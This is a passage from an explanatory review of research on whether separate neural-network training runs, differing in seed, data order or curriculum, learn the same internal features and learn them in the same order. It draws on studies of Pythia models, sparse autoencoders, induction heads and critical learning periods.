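The comparison by Nishida and colleagues has a flaw that they didn't know about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released models, which supposedly had different starting weights, had all used the same ones. These models also shared their data order with the original Pythia model of that size, so they were in effect slightly disturbed copies of it. Even so, by the end of training their weights were as far from the original's as those of models trained on the data in a different order. The result from Nishida and colleagues therefore shows that the pattern of influential texts is similar across different data orders, but it is not evidence about the effect of the starting weights.

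Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different starting weights. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on number sequences from another model picks up that model's preferences, such as a liking for dogs. This indirectly tests how compatible two models are. When the two Pythia models shared starting weights but not data order, the second picked up more of the preference than any control model in 47% of trials. When they shared data order but not starting weights, the figure was 16%. This suggests starting weights matter more, at least for this kind of compatibility. In the OLMo family, however, the figure was 37% when the models shared starting weights but not training texts, and 48% when they shared texts but not starting weights.

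In much smaller language models, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found that the two factors affected accuracy on unfamiliar inputs about equally, and that neither affected accuracy on inputs like the training data. The evidence doesn't show that either factor generally matters more.

### Harmless and important disagreement

All the PolyPythia results come from models with at most 410 million weights, trained mainly on English. Larger models reconverged faster within that range, so much larger ones may agree more closely, but the two outlier runs at the top of the range are a reason not to extrapolate with confidence. Most models that people use have also had further training to follow instructions. This may not remove the differences between seeds. According to *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026), a base model and its instruction-trained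 version agreed at 0.97 on a per-token profile of their attention, while Pythia models that differed only in their seed agreed at 0.82. (The seed comparison used longer texts, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

None of these measures shows whether a disagreement matters. If one run gives "big" the highest probability and another gives it to "large", the KL divergence can be as high as when the runs split between "yes" and "no". Kappa likewise counts every changed answer equally, whether the question is about the boiling point of water or obeying an instruction.

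An average can also hide a rare but important disagreement, as with the image classifiers that might use whiskers or ears. Fehlauer and colleagues list tokens on which the divergence between runs is about 0.41, in the middle of their range. If two runs differed drastically, with a divergence of 5, on one token in every thousand, those tokens would add only 0.005 to the average. Two runs that pursued different goals in a few unusual situations could therefore have almost the same average divergence as two runs that differed only in their choice of words.

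## Looking inside: do features and circuits recur, and in the same order?

The comparisons so far use networks' outputs. Researchers have to compare internal activity to learn whether separate runs build the same features, and they have to compare it at many checkpoints to learn whether those features appear in the same order. Few studies compare several runs at many checkpoints. Those that compare seeds mostly look at finished networks, and those that use many checkpoints mostly follow a single run.

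### Matching units one by one

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, each from a different random start. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers measured how strongly its activity across thousands of images correlated with that of every unit in the same layer of another network. They then paired units by correlation, first allowing several units to share a partner and then requiring one-to-one pairs.

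In the first layer, some units had an almost perfect counterpart in the other network, with a correlation of nearly 1, while the worst pairs correlated at about 0.3. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

The one-to-one pairs were sometimes much worse than the shared ones. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may divide the same work among different numbers of units. If one network represents faces with six units and the other with five, a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth unit with an unrelated partner.

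This distinction between single units and groups of units matters throughout the later work. The activity of a layer with 100 units is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and a feature is usually a direction in that space. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions. Li and colleagues found that separate networks learn many of the same subspaces but divide them into different directions. They compared networks only after training, so their result doesn't show whether features appear in the same order.

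### Three ways to line up two networks

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the comparison with stricter and looser definitions of "the same". Let X and Y be tables of the activity in one layer of two networks, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. The method finds the matrix M that minimises

‖X − YM‖²

and then reports the correlation between X and YM. The three measures differ in what they allow M to do:

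| Measure | What M may do | What a high score implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Mix the units in any proportions | One network's activity predicts the other's |
| Procrustes | Rotate and reflect | The images have the same arrangement in both spaces |
| Permutation | Reorder the units | The individual units match |

Kapoor and colleagues compared runs from two seeds for each of four convolutional designs. The scores for arbitrary mixtures, rotations and permutations were all highest in the early layers and fell with depth. Rotations aligned the networks almost as well as arbitrary mixtures did, so most of the difference between two seeds is a different choice of axes. Permutation scores were lower but still well above chance.

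To check whether the axes themselves recur, they rotated one network's activity at random and matched the units again. In ResNet-18, the highest permutation score in any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58 after the rotation. Separate runs of a convolutional network therefore tend to share some axes as well as the same space.

They found no such tendency in vision transformers, where a random rotation made almost no difference. They suspect that ReLU units explain the difference. ReLU units can't output negative numbers, which rules out most rotations. With two units, for example, turning the axes by 30 degrees changes the activity (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.87), which ReLU units can't produce. The only rotations or reflections that keep every possible output non-negative are those that reorder the units. Vision transformers use a smoother unit that can output slightly negative numbers, so their axes are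 less constrained.

Whether features recur individually therefore depends partly on the type of network. Two transformers could represent the same information in the same arrangement and still have no matching units.

### When the similarity arises

Kapoor and colleagues also measured the Procrustes score after each of the first ten epochs. Nearly all the similarity between networks trained from different seeds appeared during the first epoch, well before accuracy levelled off. Comparing each checkpoint with a fully trained network gave the same result. Similarity hardly changed in the earliest convolutional layers, because even untrained ones respond to images in similar ways.

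Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the images and the network design cause most of the convergence, and that the final solution to the task contributes little. The early timing of the convergence is weak evidence on its own, since a classifier also learns a lot about its task in the first epoch. Better evidence comes from networks they trained without labels, which converged just as early.

Kapoor and colleagues did not examine what happens during the first epoch, which is a full pass through ImageNet. Two runs could learn features in quite different orders during that epoch and still be just as similar by the end. The result shows that runs come to resemble each other early, but not that they learn features in the same order.

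In language models the similarity peaks early too. Kapoor and colleagues compared Pythia models with 160 million weights across seeds and checkpoints, and found that the models' internal activity was most alike after about 8 to 10 billion tokens. The similarity then stayed flat or fell slightly over the last 97% of training, although the models kept improving until 300 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measure might not capture what the models learned in that time.

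The similarity also depends on the inputs. On 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, the early layers of two runs were about as similar as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers were less similar. Two networks can therefore share features on the training distribution but respond differently outside it.

### Induction heads and the order that dependence imposes

Researchers can study order more directly in attention heads, because they can identify some heads by what they do. The best-studied example is the induction head. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

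The usual mechanism needs two parts. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position whose record contains "Ada", which is the position of "Lovelace", and copies that token. Without the previous-token head, the induction head has no record to match. This dependence gives a reason for a fixed order, separate from the differences in strength and frequency that the linear theory describes.

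*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that induction heads form in a short window early in training. Models then get better at predicting tokens that repeat an earlier sequence, and worse where a familiar token is followed by something new. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it looked the same in some small models trained on a different dataset. These comparisons vary the model or the text, so they provide little evidence about how much the timing varies when only the seed changes.

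Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found similar timing in the Pythia models. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with earlier reports of 2 to 5 billion. But the checkpoints around this point are too far apart to compare the timing closely. They are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, or roughly 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. If induction heads formed at 2.2 billion tokens in one model and 4.1 billion in another, both would first appear at the 4.2-billion-token checkpoint, even though the second model took nearly twice as long.

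### The same algorithm with different parts

Tigges and colleagues then studied whole circuits, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one task, the model has to complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They estimated how much each connection in the network mattered, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

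In the completed circuit, induction heads and similar heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group of heads uses this to turn attention away from John, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary". In models of different sizes, the name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as the ability emerged or just before.

Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that function near the end of training just as a head in a later layer gained it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step of the name task depended on the previous one, and found no sudden shifts after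 the circuit had formed.

The circuit's algorithm therefore recurs across model sizes and lasts through training, although the individual heads that implement it differ between models and change during training. Even the algorithm varies a little, since the smallest model that could do the task did it without one type of head that the larger models used. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

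Their study covers only one run at each size, so it does not compare seeds. All the Pythia models were also trained on the same text in the same order, which could make their timing more similar than it would be in independent runs. Other researchers compared ten seeds per size, as the section on language models described, and found that some abilities that depend on attention appeared at random points in training. The consistent timing of a few well-studied heads may therefore not extend to attention heads in general.

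### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Most features have no dedicated attention head. To follow them through training, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that they fitted to 32 checkpoints at once. It describes each token with a short list of active features that is the same for every checkpoint, but gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint:

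activity at checkpoint t ≈ sum over features of (feature's activation × feature's direction at t)

If a feature doesn't yet exist at a checkpoint, the crosscoder shrinks the feature's direction there almost to zero. The direction's length across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appears, grows and fades.

Ge and colleagues applied this to one training run each of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after the model had learned the frequencies of single tokens and pairs. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on the wider context came later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

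Most induction features appear after step 10,000, later than induction heads, which form within the first few thousand steps. One possible reason is that a crosscoder feature is more specific than a head, so a model first learns to copy in general and then develops many features for particular kinds of repetition. Because heads and features appear at different times, comparisons of when induction emerges in different runs have to use the same kind of component in each.

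The broader trend from simple to complex features is fairly weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's rating and the time at which it peaked was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about 10% of the variance in timing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar shift, from features that detect particular pieces of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans", to features for whole grammatical categories.

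None of this measures agreement between seeds. Ge and colleagues' two runs show roughly the same stages, but the models differ in size, and two runs are far too few to estimate how often two features swap order. The closest evidence comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who trained probes on the fifty PolyPythias runs. The probes began to succeed at similar training steps in every seed, but they covered only seven broad properties of text that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

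### What a model contains and what it can express

Researchers often date a capability by the first checkpoint at which a model gives the right answer. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that this can be later than the point at which the model has the necessary information. A language model's last step is to compare its internal state h with a list of weights w for each token, called the readout, which gives the token a score of h · w. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

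Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

where Δ means "change in". A better answer can thus come from a better internal state, a better readout or both.

They demonstrated this on the 1-billion-weight Pythia with the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same internal state, "are" became more probable. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganises fastest between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly steps 500 to 1,600. Many of the transitions described in earlier sections occur in the same period.

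They then trained three small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout made the models express the information sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Each model was trained once, from the same starting weights, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing the seed. But it shows that two runs could acquire the same features at the same time and still appear to learn a skill at different times. Skills could also appear together in every run, even if the features behind them formed in different orders, because the readout developed on the same schedule.

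### A task whose circuits come in no fixed order

The clearest counterexample to a shared order of features comes from networks small enough to reverse-engineer. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained such networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to produce a member of the set, where every combination can be undone.

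If we number the days of the week from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, they form a small group under addition. Three days after Saturday is Tuesday, so 6 + 3 = 2. There are 49 such sums, and a network that trains on some of them has to work out the rest.

A representation, in the mathematical sense, replaces each element with a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining two elements. For the days of the week, the matrices can be rotations. One option is to turn by a seventh of a circle per day. Turning by two sevenths or three sevenths works as well. By Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network turns its two inputs into such matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by how close the result is to the matrix for c. With k sevenths of a turn per day, the score is

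2 × cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 7)

which gives these values:

| Error in the answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 day either way | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| 2 days either way | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 |
| 3 days either way | −1.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 |

Any one of the three rotations can solve the whole task, because each gives the correct answer the highest score. Using two is safer because it widens the correct answer's lead over the next best. With k = 1 alone, the lead is 0.75. With k = 1 and k = 2 together, the correct answer scores 4 and the next best scores 0.80, a lead of 3.2. A network therefore benefits from learning several rotations, but the task doesn't favor learning any particular one first.

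For this group, we can say why. The three columns contain the same numbers in a different order. If we multiply every day's number by 2, going back to 0 after 6, all 49 sums remain true, but the rotation for k = 1 takes over the role of k = 2. Neither therefore has an advantage in the full table of sums. The three features are exactly tied, like patterns of equal strength in the linear network, and chance breaks the tie through the starting weights or the choice of training examples.

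Chughtai and colleagues found that all the networks they studied used this one family of circuits, but which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied from seed to seed. Seeds also produced different selections for a group without such exact ties, the group of all reorderings of five objects, whose representations have quite different sizes. They concluded that networks are universal only in a weak sense, in which a general type of solution recurs but its details don't.

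Researchers later disputed what the circuits are. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and concluded that they use a different algorithm, built from smaller groups inside the larger one. The dispute resembles the earlier one over addition on a clock face.

The counterexample also shows that runs can learn different features, in a different order, and still behave the same way. A network that uses k = 1 and one that uses k = 3 both give the correct day for every possible sum. In the maze, by contrast, a network that detects redness and one that detects doors act differently when a door isn't red or a red object isn't a door. A different order of features matters for a learned objective only if the features lead to different behavior on some input.

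### When the instrument disagrees with itself

In large networks nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers rely on tools such as sparse autoencoders to find them. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds the network's activity from a few of them at a time. It is also a trained model with random starting weights, so if researchers find different features in two networks, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

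In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them across seeds. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent across seeds than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

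Small dictionaries do much better. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% among five seeds of an autoencoder with just 15 features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, varied the size directly, using text representations from a Gemini embedding model. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees:

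| Features in the dictionary | Matched in a second seed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Each row compares only two seeds, and the largest autoencoder also used 64 features per text instead of 32, so its size may not be the only cause of the drop. The share of matched features falls, but their number rises fivefold between the last two rows. Peng and colleagues argue that a bigger dictionary recovers a longer list of real features, starting with the most common, and that the unstable features tend to be the rarer ones. As they predicted, common features were more likely to reappear in dictionaries of other sizes.

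The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder trained on the Gemma-2-2B language model, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet autoencoders trained on much less data reconstructed the network's activity nearly as well, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

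### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature that fails to reappear may still belong to something that does. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional part of the activity with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

and another describes the same part with

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions of length 1, and every point in the space can be written as a combination of the directions in either set. But the highest cosine between a direction in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, the match rate is zero, even though the two autoencoders have learned exactly the same subspace.

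In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that much of the instability is of this kind. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group in almost none.

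The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. But together, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were largely the same across seeds. Li and colleagues found something similar in 2015 for the units of separate networks, whereas here the network stayed the same.

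Researchers who compare features between two training runs therefore need a baseline from a single network. If two autoencoders applied to one network match on only 54.5% of features, we'd expect about the same match rate between two networks with identical features. Separate networks also have no common axes, so researchers can't compare feature directions directly. They have to compare which inputs activate each feature, and the number of matches depends on how high a correlation they require. Peng and colleagues matched about 11,000 of 131,000 features between the Gemini model and another embedding model when they required a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 when they required 0.5.

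The tool's instability probably also biases comparisons of order. Researchers can compare when a feature appears in two runs only if they can find it in both, and the features they find reliably are mostly the common ones. If common features are also learned in the most consistent order, as common words are, a rank correlation over the matched features will overstate how consistent the order is for the rest.

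## Experiments that change the order on purpose

In many networks, a new seed hardly changes the order in which features are learned, so researchers have changed the order deliberately to see whether it affects the final model. They have hidden a feature at first, penalised a feature for a while, trained the network on something else beforehand, or rearranged the same training examples. All of these methods except the last change something besides the order, which makes their results harder to interpret.

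### How an early feature can block a later one

Suppose a single-layer classifier has to recognise doors in the maze where every door is red and nothing else is. It receives one number for "red" and one for "door", each +1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and its probability for "this is the goal" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). On training images the two numbers always agree, so the probability it gives to the right answer is

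p = 1 / (1 + e^−(red weight + door weight))

With the usual loss for classifiers, −ln p, gradient descent raises the weight of each visible feature at the rate 1 − p. Both weights start at zero, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

We can change the order by hiding one feature for the first 100 units of time, then showing both for the next 100. Blurring the pictures would hide the door's shape, and making them greyscale would hide its colour.

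| First half of training | Red weight | Door weight | Confidence on training images | Probability that a blue door is the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both visible | 2.99 | 2.99 | 99.7% | 50% |
| Only colour visible | 5.13 | 0.56 | 99.7% | 1% |
| Only shape visible | 0.56 | 5.13 | 99.7% | 99% |

The classifier is already 99% confident by the time the second feature becomes visible, so gradient starvation slows the growth of that feature's weight. The three classifiers perform equally well on the training images but give completely different answers about a blue door.

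Longer training on both features doesn't close the gap between the two weights, which stays at 4.57 because they then grow at the same rate. Weight decay, a common setting that continually shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, would slowly close the gap and make all three classifiers the same, because it leaves this classifier's loss with only one minimum. The order can have a permanent effect despite weight decay only if the network has hidden layers, which can give the loss several minima.

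*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* later proved that, in a simplified network with weight decay, making one feature stronger can reduce the network's final response to a weaker one. That network has a single best solution, so the theorem concerns the strength of features and doesn't show that the order in which they are learned matters.

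The same paper tested the mechanism on handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, which limits a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient nearly vanishes, raised this to 68.4%. The network trained with the penalty still used colour when the images contained nothing else, so it had learned shape in addition to colour. This supports the mechanism, although the researchers chose the size of the penalty using the test images, and they changed the loss rather than the order of learning.

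### Delaying syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with a normal step in the training of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. Partway through ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly start to focus on grammatically related words, for example linking "nests" to "ugly" in "ugly nests". This pattern, called syntactic attention structure, appeared within a short window in all three seeds, and scores on the BLiMP grammar tests rose soon afterwards.

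To suppress this structure, they added a penalty to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

The penalty stayed on throughout training in some runs and was removed at a chosen step in others. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
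| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention did lasting damage to the models' grammar. Comparing ordinary runs with different seeds would not have revealed this, since the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with scores on the BLiMP grammar benchmark across 25 such runs of BERT.

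Brief suppression is the better test of order because the delayed and ordinary models train on the same loss after step 3,000. The delayed models had a slightly lower loss at step 100,000, but Chen and colleagues had picked the 3,000-step version for that reason, and by step 300,000 there was no significant difference in quality. The delayed models' internal representations were about as similar to those of ordinary runs as ordinary runs' were to each other. Their output probabilities still differed from those of ordinary runs by more than ordinary runs differed among themselves, and this gap had stopped shrinking. The delay therefore seems to have had a lasting effect on the models' predictions without affecting their average quality.

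Longer suppression had larger effects. Around step 6,000, the suppressed models began to improve in another way, apparently by relying more on distant context. If the penalty stayed on well beyond this point, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. The worst models were those whose penalty was removed during this shift. Among the temporarily suppressed models, Chen and colleagues report results at step 300,000 only for those suppressed for 3,000 steps, so models suppressed for longer may have partly caught up later.

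### Blurred images and critical periods

A critical learning period is a stage of training when a temporary problem with the data does permanent harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for one by training image classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures. They shrank each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to the original pictures and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network saw the same number of clear images.

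If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never fully recovered, and the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30 and little or none when it began late in training.

Other changes to the early data had almost no lasting effect. Networks that started on upside-down pictures, or with the class labels swapped, soon caught up once the data returned to normal. Even replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred pictures learns that there is no fine detail to use, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures. The harm therefore seems to come from an early solution that works fairly well, as gradient starvation would predict, though they didn't test that explanation. They point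 instead to how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. This dependence rises early in training and then falls, closely matching the periods when blur does the most damage.

The effect appeared with a constant learning rate, in several network designs, and with another training method. It was larger in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) extended the finding to networks without nonlinear units. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for a systematic way to identify the epoch when a critical period occurs.

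### Pretraining that hampers later learning

Pretraining on one kind of data usually helps a network learn another, but it can also hinder learning. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on ordinary text and then on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python.

Pretraining on text helped a lot when Python was scarce. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it helped about as much as adding 1,000 times that amount of Python. But when Python was plentiful, the smallest models did better without the text. Pretrained models of this size never caught up with those trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model would need to get almost all the available benefit. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the weights seem to set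 in a form that no longer adapts well.

They had chosen their training settings for models that start from random weights, and they acknowledge that better settings might have removed the problem. They also say that large models may behave differently. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) suggests that ossification is why pretraining helped its models less as the later dataset grew. This is weaker evidence of ossification than actual harm would be, because any head start matters less when there is plenty of data. Neither study compared training on A then B with training on B then A, so they show that earlier training can hamper later learning, but not how much the order matters.

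### The same abilities, represented more or less strongly

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) compared two features directly in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to compute two properties. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. Each property had its own output, so learning one could not make the other unnecessary.

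The networks learned both properties perfectly, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. To test whether this was because the networks had learned it first, Lampinen and colleagues trained some of them on the hard property alone until they mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy property still accounted for more of the variation.

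A network can compute the hard property in several ways, so parts of the computation may be present even where the final answer isn't. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap between the easy and hard properties disappeared, and sometimes slightly reversed, in networks that had learned the hard property first. It remained large in networks that had learned both together. The easy property therefore seems to dominate partly because it is learned first and partly because there are fewer ways to represent it. *Representation biases* (2025), a later discussion of these experiments, also concludes that learning order is only part of the explanation.

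A network can represent a feature it learned later more strongly than one it learned first. ResNet image networks learned to recognise colour before shape, yet in one experiment they represented shape more strongly.

A difference in how strongly a network represents features can matter even if accuracy is the same. When Lampinen and colleagues altered a network's internal activity, they needed a much smaller change to flip its answer about the hard property than about the easy one. Researchers who look only at the largest patterns in a network's activity could also miss a weakly represented feature that the network uses. But these networks gave the same answers on new test data regardless of learning order, so the experiment doesn't show that the order changes what a network does.

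### The same examples in a different order

The most direct experiments keep the training examples fixed and change only their order. The largest effect comes from a small arithmetic task in *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026). Networks learned arithmetic modulo 9,973, where numbers wrap around to 0 at 9,973, from 0.3% of the possible inputs. With a new shuffle every epoch, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. With the same order every epoch, accuracy reached 99.5% after 487 epochs for one order and 659 for another. A third fixed order prevented learning altogether.

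The order of the examples also influenced which features the networks learned. In the networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the choice among equally good rotations varied with the seed. In LeDoux's networks, the main frequency matched the pattern in the order of the examples and was the same for every seed tested. Small, consistent pushes can therefore settle a choice that would otherwise be left to chance. However, training rarely repeats one order for hundreds of epochs, and ordinary shuffling cancels most of these pushes.

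Order can also matter when people fine-tune language models. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) trained models on pairs of instruction datasets, one after the other. Within a pair, the runs used the same examples, seed and number of steps, and differed only in which dataset came last. In one case, one order improved accuracy on the target task by 7.75 percentage points over mixing the datasets. With three seeds per order, the experiment could only detect effects of about two points or more. The paper's measure of how much each dataset helped the target did not reliably predict the better order.

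An effect like this may have the opposite cause to gradient starvation. If training on the second dataset partly overwrites what the model learned from the first, the model favors whatever it learned last. Order can therefore matter even if early features do not persist. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) found that networks learning several tasks in sequence had lower error when successive tasks were dissimilar.

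### Curricula for language models

A curriculum presents training data in a planned order, often from easy to hard. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, using the same text samples in different orders. They sorted the samples by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs, and compared the results with those from a random order.

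Elgaar and Amiri identified phases of training with the method that van der Wal and colleagues had used for the PolyPythias. At the smallest size, models went through the same five phases whichever of the four orders they were trained in, and the order mainly changed how long each phase lasted. But the method identifies phases from 14 summary statistics of the weights, so two models could learn individual features in different orders and still appear to go through the same phases.

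A few grammatical skills did depend on the order. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, with the largest gains in the smallest models and none at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases with superlative quantifiers by about 14 points. These average changes are larger than the usual gap of about 3 points between the best and worst of three seeds on a grammatical skill. However, Elgaar and Amiri trained several seeds only at the two smallest sizes, and some large differences will arise by chance among dozens of skills.

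The direction of the order also mattered, since reversing the verb order in a small model removed its late advantage in accuracy. But the verbs themselves may not be the cause, because sorting also changed when the models saw each kind of source. For example, sorting by word frequency put much of the computer code early in training.

In larger models, the effect on overall scores is usually modest. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained models with half a billion weights on the same 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of six measures of difficulty. Most of the sorted orders gave an early lead, which then shrank to little or nothing. The best order raised the peak score by 1.8%, but they trained only one model per order, so some of that may be chance. When they used a curriculum only as a warm-up before random training, the gains reached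 3.5%.

Curricula may help more when data are limited. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by their estimated influence on the model. Among the curricula it tried, the largest reported gains over random order were 12.42 points for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 4.62 points for Llama models.

### Grokking and steady learning

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it suddenly improves on test data. According to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), the leading explanation is that the network stays in the "lazy" regime for a long time, so it starts learning useful features late.

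Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, asked whether grokking leads to a different final network. They trained networks with the same data, design and settings, and induced grokking by making the starting weights larger. They counted a run as grokking if the network took more than twice as long to master the test data as the training data.

One task was to tell ordered from disordered grids in the Ising model, a simple physical model in which each cell points up or down. Nearly every neuron in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring cells point in opposite directions, whether or not the networks had grokked. The other task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Both groups of networks developed neurons tuned to single frequencies.

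The networks differed in how efficiently they stored these features. In the addition task, some steadily trained networks could lose far more of their weights than any grokked network and still keep their accuracy. The difference depended on the training settings, and a larger batch size removed it. *Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, 2025), an abstract for the American Physical Society, reported that the features also matched on a third task, recognising handwritten digits, and that efficiency could differ by up to a factor of ten.

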